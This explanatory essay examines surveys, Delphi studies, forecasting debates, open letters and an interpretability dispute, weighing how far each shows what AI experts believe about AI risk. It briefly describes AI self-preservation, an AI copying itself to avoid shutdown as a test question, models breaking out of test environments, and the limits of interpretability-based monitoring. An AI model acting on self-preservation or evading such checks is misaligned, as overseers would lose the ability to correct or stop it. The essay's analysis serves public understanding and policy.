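A legislator could fairly conclude from the UCL survey that a bill aimed only at extinction would leave out the concerns most respondents would raise first. The survey doesn't show that 97% of researchers dismiss extinction, because it didn't ask them how likely it was. The AI Impacts figures support the claim that the typical respondent does not treat the risk of extinction as negligible, but they don't show that researchers want legislators to deal with it first.

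### Whether knowledge makes researchers worry

In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The team did not define the term, which usually means AI that can do most of what humans can. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. People who expect AI to become very capable seem more likely to worry about catastrophe.

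Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for other differences between worried and unworried experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They said how much they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew various technical ideas, including four from AI safety research.

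The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced AI to act as an agent with a drive to preserve itself. Respondents in the first cluster knew less about safety research. Most respondents had at best heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew this idea better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated".

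Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, a legislator should give less weight to sceptics who haven't read the research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation could also arise because people read about what worries them, and someone who finds the idea of rogue AI silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that reading more safety research would change sceptics' minds.

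The way Field found the respondents makes self-selection even more plausible. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They made up only 9% of the sample, about ten people at most. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. If they also scored about two points higher than the rest on the five-point scale for familiarity with instrumental convergence, then with a typical spread of answers, those few people would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2 even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among everyone else.

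Field included a small experiment, which can separate the two explanations better than a correlation can. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have changed more minds than the article did. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that the texts made a difference. This is weak evidence against the knowledge explanation, because only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, and five minutes of reading is too little to make anyone well read.

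The AI Impacts results support the same conclusion, since respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. Knowledge may still affect some people's views, but Field's data don't justify telling a legislator that sceptics would worry if they understood the subject. A sceptic could use the same survey to argue, just as badly, that worried researchers don't understand machine learning, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with its ordinary concepts.

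In the same survey, 77% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent with each other. A lobbyist who quoted only one of them could give a committee the wrong idea of where the respondents stand.

Field's abstract exaggerates how few experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the figure as 21%, but in the results that is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well, and many more had heard of it.

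### Showing experts each other's answers

A Delphi study gives experts more information than a single text does. Each expert answers a questionnaire separately and explains their answers. The organisers then show everyone how the group answered and the reasons given, without names, and each expert can revise their answers. The process repeats for several rounds.

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants saw charts of the group's ratings, other people's comments and a summary of those comments. The form already contained their own earlier answers, so they had to enter a new answer only if they wanted to change one. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

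This method can resolve accidental disagreement. Two experts may give different ratings because they read a definition differently, and seeing each other's reasons can fix that. Anonymity also means that a junior researcher doesn't have to defer to a famous one. But a chart of the group's answers also shows everyone which answers are most common. An unsure expert can move towards those answers without learning anything, and people with unusual views may drop out. Either would make the group look more united without making it better informed.

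Checking whether the method uncovered real agreement or created it requires comparing the first round with the last, because only the first-round answers are independent of the group's. If people later converged and could point to an argument that persuaded them, the method probably uncovered real agreement. If they drifted towards the middle for no stated reason, it probably created some. The team has published its data, which should help outsiders to check. Without that comparison, the final answers are closer to a joint report by 272 people than to 272 separate opinions.

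After three rounds, the panel still had not reached consensus on every rating. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority were on the median itself. (The paper gives the required majority as over 60% in one place and over 50% in another.) For most of the 24 risks, the panel agreed by this rule that AI users or the wider public are highly vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI have a high or primary responsibility to act.

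The team did not apply the rule to the probability of catastrophe, and it reports that the experts diverged sharply on that question. Yet the top takeaway on the study's public website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes" over five years. The text underneath attributes this to expert judgment, but someone who reads only the headline will take it for a measured fact.

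The 10% is also a mean, which a few high answers can raise considerably. If 85 of 100 experts say 2% and the other 15 say 60%, the mean is 10.7%, far above what most of them think. "Catastrophic" also covers outcomes far less severe than extinction. An outcome qualifies if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks were already costing more than that every year. An expert could therefore give a high answer based on financial losses alone.

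The panel doesn't represent AI researchers in general. Members needed two years in a relevant role or at least three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. Some nominated themselves through a public form, and they rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more concerned than other experts. They disclose that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design. A legislator can reasonably use the study to see whom risk specialists hold responsible, but should be more careful with its probability estimates.

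### Eight weeks of argument

The Delphi participants could read each other's comments but never had to answer them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants debate each other online and by video over eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that they also read background material and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

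The two groups' estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though not necessarily because the sceptics had persuaded them. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

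Members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain much of the disagreement, at least with sceptics of this kind. Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out.

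The two groups disagreed much less when the institute changed the question:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
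| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of more than 160, while those for severe harm over a thousand years are 30% and 40%. The thousand-year question also covered more outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, so the longer period is not the only reason for the higher numbers. Still, someone could quote real figures from the same 22 people to argue either that experts are deeply divided or that they nearly agree.

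The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so neither median represents the view of a profession. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned experts. The study can show why the two groups disagree, but not how many people hold each view.

Some of the sceptics also explained what they thought should follow from their low numbers, which may be the most useful part for a legislator. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. People can disagree widely about a probability and still want similar laws, so a legislator who hears two experts give very different numbers should also ask what each would do.

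### What a forecasting record adds

A forecast can be checked against what happens, unlike a statement of what worries someone. If respondents all share a mistaken assumption, surveying more of them will not correct it, but comparing their forecasts with results can expose the error and show which way to adjust for it. A good record can still be misleading, because people who always predict fast progress will look accurate while progress is fast. Their record means more if it includes some correct predictions of delay.

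Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their Delphi panellists are risk specialists rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. The panel's probabilities may therefore be less well calibrated than forecasters' would be, so events it calls 10% likely may not happen about one time in ten. The researchers chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They say the panel's figures are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, but only to within a factor of ten.

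A good forecasting record is much less useful for judging someone's estimates of catastrophe, because a person could have an excellent record on AI progress and still be badly wrong about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction. In the 2023 debates, both sides thought very capable AI was likely this century. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes, meaning that the answers would not have changed people's estimates of the risk much.

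The participants looked hard for questions that would settle more of the argument by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

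## Open letters and signed statements, 2023 to 2026

Surveys of researchers about AI risk include those who disagree, whereas a signed statement records only agreement. Its organisers can also adjust the wording until enough well-known people will sign. A signed statement is easier to explain to a legislator than a survey with four versions of one question. Four signed statements shaped the debate about AI risk between 2023 and 2026, and the requests in them were very different.

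### What the four texts asked for

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, organised the first of these letters in March 2023. According to the summary in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), it called on AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers soon signed, including Elon Musk. The letter warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", according to a New York Times report quoted in techyes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*.

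In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't call for any specific action. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* recounts. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

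The Future of Life Institute went much further in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until superintelligence had strong public support and there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement makes expert consensus a condition for lifting the ban, but doesn't define which experts would count or how many would have to agree.

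Only employees of the companies that build the most advanced models could sign "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It warned of a "real risk" that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026).

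Some reporters described this request as stronger than it was. CNN reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development, but the letter asks for the means to slow it in case that becomes necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories, and he says "They don't want a pause" in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

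### Whose names are on the lists

Organisers have become more careful about names since the Oregon Petition. The Future of Life Institute confirms each signatory's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review each published signature. It marks a signature as verified if it has been in direct contact with the signatory or can link to a public statement in which they say they signed. CAIS also confirmed signatures by email, and its organisers published only names they considered to have met a certain standard, because they thought this would give the statement more authority.

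These checks confirm that a real person signed, but not that the person knows much about AI. The CAIS bar also makes a list of signatories look more distinguished than the group of people who tried to sign. The October 2025 statement is an extreme case of mixed expertise. Prince Harry's signature, for example, is presumably genuine but gives legislators no evidence about whether superintelligence is controllable.

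The July 2026 letter has a more relevant pool of signatories, though "employees" is a wider category than "researchers". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the launch-day list of 1,134 signatories, which includes a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive who sells to the public sector. Nearly a quarter (267) are anonymous, which protects people who fear for their jobs but prevents outsiders from checking what work they do.

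### Estimating the missing denominator

The number of signatures depends heavily on how long organisers keep collecting them. When the Statement on Superintelligence came out, AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories. The Future of Life Institute announced over 15,000 the same day, after opening the statement to the public. The total had passed 50,000 by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the institute's page later showed 134,015. This almost two-hundredfold increase in signatures does not mean that support for a ban grew by the same amount.

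For most open letters no one can say what share of the field signed, because there is no list of the people who could have. The 2026 letter is an exception, since its signatories had to work for a small number of companies. The AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the signatures from three of them by the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the figures:

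| Company | Signatures, 28 July 2026 | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The estimate is rough, and the Google row is the least reliable because people from all over Google signed, while the whole company employs many times the 10,219 people counted here. The headcounts also include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, and few legislators would ask them about extinction risk. If only a third of the 26,259 did technical work and every signatory came from that third, the share would be 12.5%. The letter later gained more signatures, reaching 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026) and then 1,386, but these would raise the overall share by only about one percentage point.

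Some of the 96% who did not sign may never have seen the letter, and others may have agreed with it but worried about their careers or disliked petitions. The share of staff who support the request could therefore in principle be anything from about 4% to nearly 100%. The AI Impacts surveys leave a similarly wide range, but their organisers chose whom to invite and also counted the people who disagreed.

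Supporters still described the letter as a consensus. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed it, was glad that "this is consensus across labs", and Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that there was "such strong consensus". They may have meant that people at rival companies agreed, which is true and surprising. But about one in 24 of the people who build AI had signed the letter, so it does not show that a large majority of them agreed, which is what a legislator might take "consensus" to mean.

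The list is good evidence about a much smaller group, the chief scientists at the leading American AI companies. The heads of science at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines signed, and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* adds Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz found only Elon Musk's AI company conspicuously missing. "Nearly all the chief scientists at the leading American AI companies signed" is more accurate than "AI workers agree", and probably more impressive.

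### One text, many policies

People who want different laws may sign the same short statement. Hinton and Bengio signed the CAIS sentence and later the call to prohibit superintelligence. The three chief executives who signed the CAIS sentence kept building more capable models. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that by July 2026 two of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, were asking for an international body to vet the most advanced systems. The third, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the pacing letter. The signatories had already split in 2024 over California's AI safety bill, which Hinton and Bengio backed and OpenAI opposed.

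The signatories of the July 2026 letter disagree at least as much. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. He has endorsed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. A legislator couldn't tell from any of these signatures how the signatory would want her to vote on the Sanders bill.

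Mowshowitz considers this good drafting because he thinks the letter says as much as it could without losing important signatories. He describes a phrase about "emerging risks" as "maximally ambiguous on purpose". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that readers will take that phrase to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signatories mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz is probably right about how to get signatures, but if organisers choose the wording to maximise the count, a high count partly reflects how little the text commits people to.

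Even the people who wrote or promoted a text can disagree about what it means. In the press release for the October 2025 statement, Tegmark said "experts want to ban" superintelligence. In the same release, Stuart Russell, one of the best-known experts to sign, said the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures.

The CAIS sentence hides disagreement about probability as well as policy. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it, since both could sensibly want governments to make reducing the risk a priority. The sentence rules out the view that the risk is negligible, so it is useful against the claim that no serious researcher worries about extinction, but it can't show how large the signatories think the risk is.

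### What happens when people can say no

Pollsters have put the CAIS sentence to groups whose members could disagree with it. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, 70% agreed. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned it. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey by their student association. Among 89 people who attended Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards. (Soares co-wrote the paper that reports these results.)

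Support for the same sentence ranged from 40% to 96% across three groups, none of which consisted of AI researchers. Differences in membership may not explain all of this variation, because the groups answered at different times and AI advanced a great deal between the first poll and the last. A few hundred researchers' signatures on a statement would be compatible with either 40% or 96% of the whole field agreeing with it.

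Polls can be misquoted too. The Future of Life Institute released its own US poll with the October 2025 statement. It found that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but people who don't support unregulated development may want many different things, and some may have no opinion. The 64% figure is a much better measure of what he was claiming.

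### Why the counts cannot be added

The four lists overlap, so adding them together to say that more than 100,000 people, including thousands of experts, have warned about AI would count some people more than once. Hinton and Bengio would be counted at least twice, and Amodei would be counted for both the CAIS sentence and the pacing letter. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 with a warning about AI, was already on the July list, so his resignation did not increase the number of people who had expressed concern.

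Removing duplicates would not make the remaining signatures independent. Visitors to the pacing letter's website saw the running total and a list that started with the most senior names before they decided whether to sign. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge is something everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. A public letter is a good way to create it, and employees who each thought they were alone may need it before they can act. But a public list also makes it easier for people to copy each other. If the signatories' errors are even modestly correlated, the effective-number formula implies that signatures after the first hundred add almost no evidence.

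The signatories' comments are better evidence of independent thought than the number of signatures. On launch day, 70 of the 1,134 signatories had left a comment, and some gave reasons from their own work. Dawn Song of Meta cited her tests of whether AI agents can find and exploit real software flaws. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, was shocked by the recent pace of progress. A committee would learn more by asking Song and Rahtz what they had observed than by counting the other signatures.

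The same caution applies to letters on the other side of the debate. Willison notes that an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came out only days before the pacing letter, and that Anthropic did not sign it. The two requests can be reconciled, and some people might support both. A legislator can't tell which request has more support in the field by comparing the two lists of signatories.

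### Signing against an employer's interest

The best argument for taking employees' signatures seriously is that employees who publicly criticise an AI company may lose their jobs or valuable shares, whereas respondents to an anonymous survey risk nothing. The Hill reported on a June 2024 letter from 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Six stayed anonymous. People are unlikely to take such a risk for a view they don't hold, so each signature is stronger evidence than a survey answer.

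How strongly a signature indicates belief in a letter depends on how likely a person would be to sign without believing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an employer is hostile to a letter, and 2% of the staff who believe it sign, along with 0.1% of those who don't. Believers are then 20 times as likely to sign as non-believers. Now suppose the boss has signed, and as a result 12% of believers and 4% of non-believers sign too. Believers are then only three times as likely to sign, so the letter gets far more signatures but each is much weaker evidence of belief.

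Company approval of "Pacing the Frontier" was unusually strong. Amodei signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The day after its release, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI employees who signed were therefore agreeing with a text their company had helped write. Some may have signed before they knew this, since the petition had circulated among staff before its release, but anyone who signed later had little reason to fear management.

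The defence is stronger for other signatories. Google gave reporters a neutral statement about its commitment to safety, and Meta declined to comment. Google and Meta employees made up about 22% of the list on launch day. But Meta's chief scientist and two senior people at Google DeepMind had signed, which must have reassured junior staff. Some signatories from each of the four companies, including Anthropic, stayed anonymous, so some people evidently still saw a risk. The anonymous share was about half that of the 2024 letter, but that letter had only 13 names, so the comparison is weak.

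The share of staff who signed was also highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. The chief executive's approval may have made signing less risky for employees, or Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded company, may hire more people who worry about AI. The signature counts are equally consistent with both explanations.

The companies' endorsements could themselves be statements against interest, since investors have paid for rapid progress. President Trump cited this as grounds for suspicion. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". But if the rules would bankrupt the companies, their leaders' support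 is a reason to believe them, because few people would ruin themselves to promote a claim they knew was false.

A sceptic has a stronger argument, which is that the letter doesn't threaten the companies at all. It calls on the government to develop tools and doesn't require any company to slow down now. If governments later imposed a slower pace, it would apply to competitors too, sparing each company the cost of racing and perhaps protecting the current leaders from newcomers. The letter's claim that companies may be close to automating AI research might also appeal to investors. None of this shows that the executives are insincere, and rules on development would still carry commercial risk for them. But they risked much less by endorsing the letter than it appears, and their staff risked even less by signing it.

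### A paper with 22 authors

On 28 September 2026 Hinton, Bengio and 20 others published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper that sets out an argument readers can test. The 20 others include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that these three took part in a personal capacity.

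The argument starts from the fact that only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI systems. If AI could do their jobs as well as the best of them, a company could run many copies at once and have the equivalent of millions of researchers. These would help build better successors, which would speed up the work again. In the resulting "intelligence explosion", years of progress would take months or less.

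Whether that happens depends on how much progress extra research effort produces. The paper measures this with a quantity called r (explained in a Chinese news report, 董, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*). If r is above 1, each gain in research capacity produces enough progress to make the next gain come faster. If it is below 1, progress slows down. Central estimates of r, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, are about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI research becomes fully automated and similar returns continue, progress could be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

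The paper also gives reasons why this might not happen. Limited computing hardware could hold the process back, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and returns to research may diminish. It describes its evidence as preliminary and attributes the prospect of full automation within a few years to "some experts". It recommends auditors inside the companies, compulsory reporting of how much research AI is doing, and ways to limit the pace.

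A legislator can check this more closely than a petition by asking another economist or computer scientist whether r will stay above 1, or whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration. The answer should change how seriously she takes the five-week figure. The pacing letter includes the same worry but describes it only as "a real risk", with no figure that a critic could recalculate.

The number of authors adds little to the argument, because co-authors agree on a text together and their 22 names are closer to one joint judgment than to 22 separate ones. Pachocki, Clark and Song had also signed the July letter. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and is far less worried, took no part, as HotNews.ro reported in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. Some of the key evidence comes from companies that employ co-authors,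 such as Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision. Those employers are named, so readers can take the connection into account.

News headlines left out some of the argument's conditions. The Chinese report's headline says that a year of progress may take only five weeks, but the assumptions about automation and returns appear only in the body of the article. In South Korea, the headline of 최 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망*, warns of human extinction if there is an intelligence explosion, although the article describes extinction as the extreme case.

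## An investor's claim to Parliament that AI models are no longer opaque

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee that researchers had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of knowing why an AI model gives the answer it does. The claim was about the field's progress rather than its members' opinions, but a peer who believed it would wrongly assume that the people working on the problem agreed.

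### The claim and the policy it supported

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the firm's statement to Parliament. The firm acknowledged that advocates of AI safety guidelines often describe AI models as black boxes, "where the logic behind their conclusions is not transparent". It then said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that these advancements were "ensuring the integrity of open-source code models". The firm named no advance, researcher or paper in the passage.

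The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superintelligence would kill everyone and are not neutral about the firm. But commenters on *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024), a LessWrong forum post, also trace the passage to the firm's submission to Parliament and to a letter to President Biden.

The letter dates from early November 2023, just after Biden signed an executive order on AI. McNamara (2023), a supporter, wrote in *Open Source AI* that the letter objected to the order's broad definitions as a threat to open-source AI. The signatories included the firm's founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen, and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, also claimed at a US Senate forum that AI models are no longer opaque.

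Governments have considered special rules for open models partly because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. In its *Written evidence on Large Language Models*, Andreessen Horowitz argued against restricting open models, saying that academics can't afford to train large models themselves and would have little to study without open ones. The firm also warned that "overbearing regulations" could hand technological leadership to China. Horowitz told Axios, in *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), that parts of Biden's order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour dominant companies.

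The claim that AI models are no longer opaque removed an obstacle to this argument. There is a case for testing a model before release, especially if the release is irreversible, when nobody can tell from its internals how it will behave. That case is weaker if researchers can read the model's reasoning.

*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that the firm had invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and that Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. Facebook's parent company, Meta, was giving away its Llama models, while OpenAI kept its best models closed, so the firm stood to gain from light regulation of either open or closed models. It later led the opposition to California's AI safety bill and became a large political donor. Peers could see from the firm's name that the submission came from an investor, but the name didn't show which companies it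 had invested in.

### What researchers can read inside a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and no engineer decides what any particular number is for. To answer a question, the model uses the weights to calculate temporary numbers, called activations, and then the answer. Anyone who has the weights can look at all of these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they mean. Interpretability researchers try to do this.

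*If Anyone Builds It* compares this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in the program because they had put each one there for a reason.

Individual artificial neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates these by redescribing the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers infer what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it most. In October 2023, a month before the letter to Biden, Anthropic announced that this had worked on a small model. The advance was much publicised, but it explained only part of a model with a single layer, and commercial models have dozens.

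In a May 2024 paper, Anthropic extended the method to a large model. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher, had published ten predictions about what the paper would achieve, and by his count it achieved three. He praised its experiments, but the paper did not show that the method could compete with existing ways of finding and removing harmful behaviour.

Another weakness came up in the comments under his post. One feature seemed to represent the idea of an AI becoming uncontrollable. Ideally, it would activate strongly on text about that idea and weakly on text that only touches on it. But Aaron Scher found that it barely activated on some highly relevant passages, including a line about destroying all rival technology. He admitted that he had picked that example himself, but if such cases are common, an alarm based on this feature would have to go off at very weak activations to avoid missing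 some of the text it was built to catch.

By the end of 2024 researchers could sometimes trace a model's mistake to specific activity inside it. Many models at the time answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron in a small Llama model and trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the Llama model made this mistake, the active neurons included some associated with the 9/11 attacks, other dates and Bible verses. As dates or verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model got the answer right.

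Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line computer program. Knowing roughly what millions of positions are associated with is much less than knowing exactly what one of them does.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists what the field can't yet do. Casper co-wrote it with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, including members of the Anthropic team he had accused of overselling its work. They disagree about how much progress the field has made, but the paper they wrote together suggests that the field's main problem remains unsolved.

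Neel Nanda, another co-author, runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In a later interview, excerpted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He doesn't see a realistic way for interpretability to give the robust guarantees some people want from it. In July 2026, the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were still warning that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand it.

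Telling a legislator that researchers understand nothing would also be wrong. Nanda told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". If Anyone Builds It is more pessimistic, and puts the field at less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, though it acknowledges that this figure wasn't calculated. Researchers can identify some of the concepts a model is using, and can sometimes change its behaviour by strengthening or weakening one. They can't fully explain why it gave a particular answer. They also can't inspect a model and certify that it has no dangerous tendencies, which "ensuring the integrity" of the model would require.

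### Denials and concessions

Nanda publicly denied the claim. In a signed comment under Casper's post, he accused the firm of telling "bald faced lies to major governments". *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him elsewhere as writing that the statement was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". It also quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who thought it "quite accurate" to say that people don't understand how neural networks work.

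*Lies and deception* (Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely, 2024) quotes Nanda calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". His statement is itself a claim about expert agreement, and no survey supports it. Nanda also works for a company that sells closed models and might benefit from rules on open ones, and his field attracts more money if its problem looks unsolved. But researchers also have reasons to advertise success, and Casper complained that Anthropic did so too eagerly.

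Refuting the firm's claim takes much less than a consensus. If the people who run the leading interpretability teams can't read a model's reasoning, it is very unlikely that someone else has solved the problem without their hearing about it.

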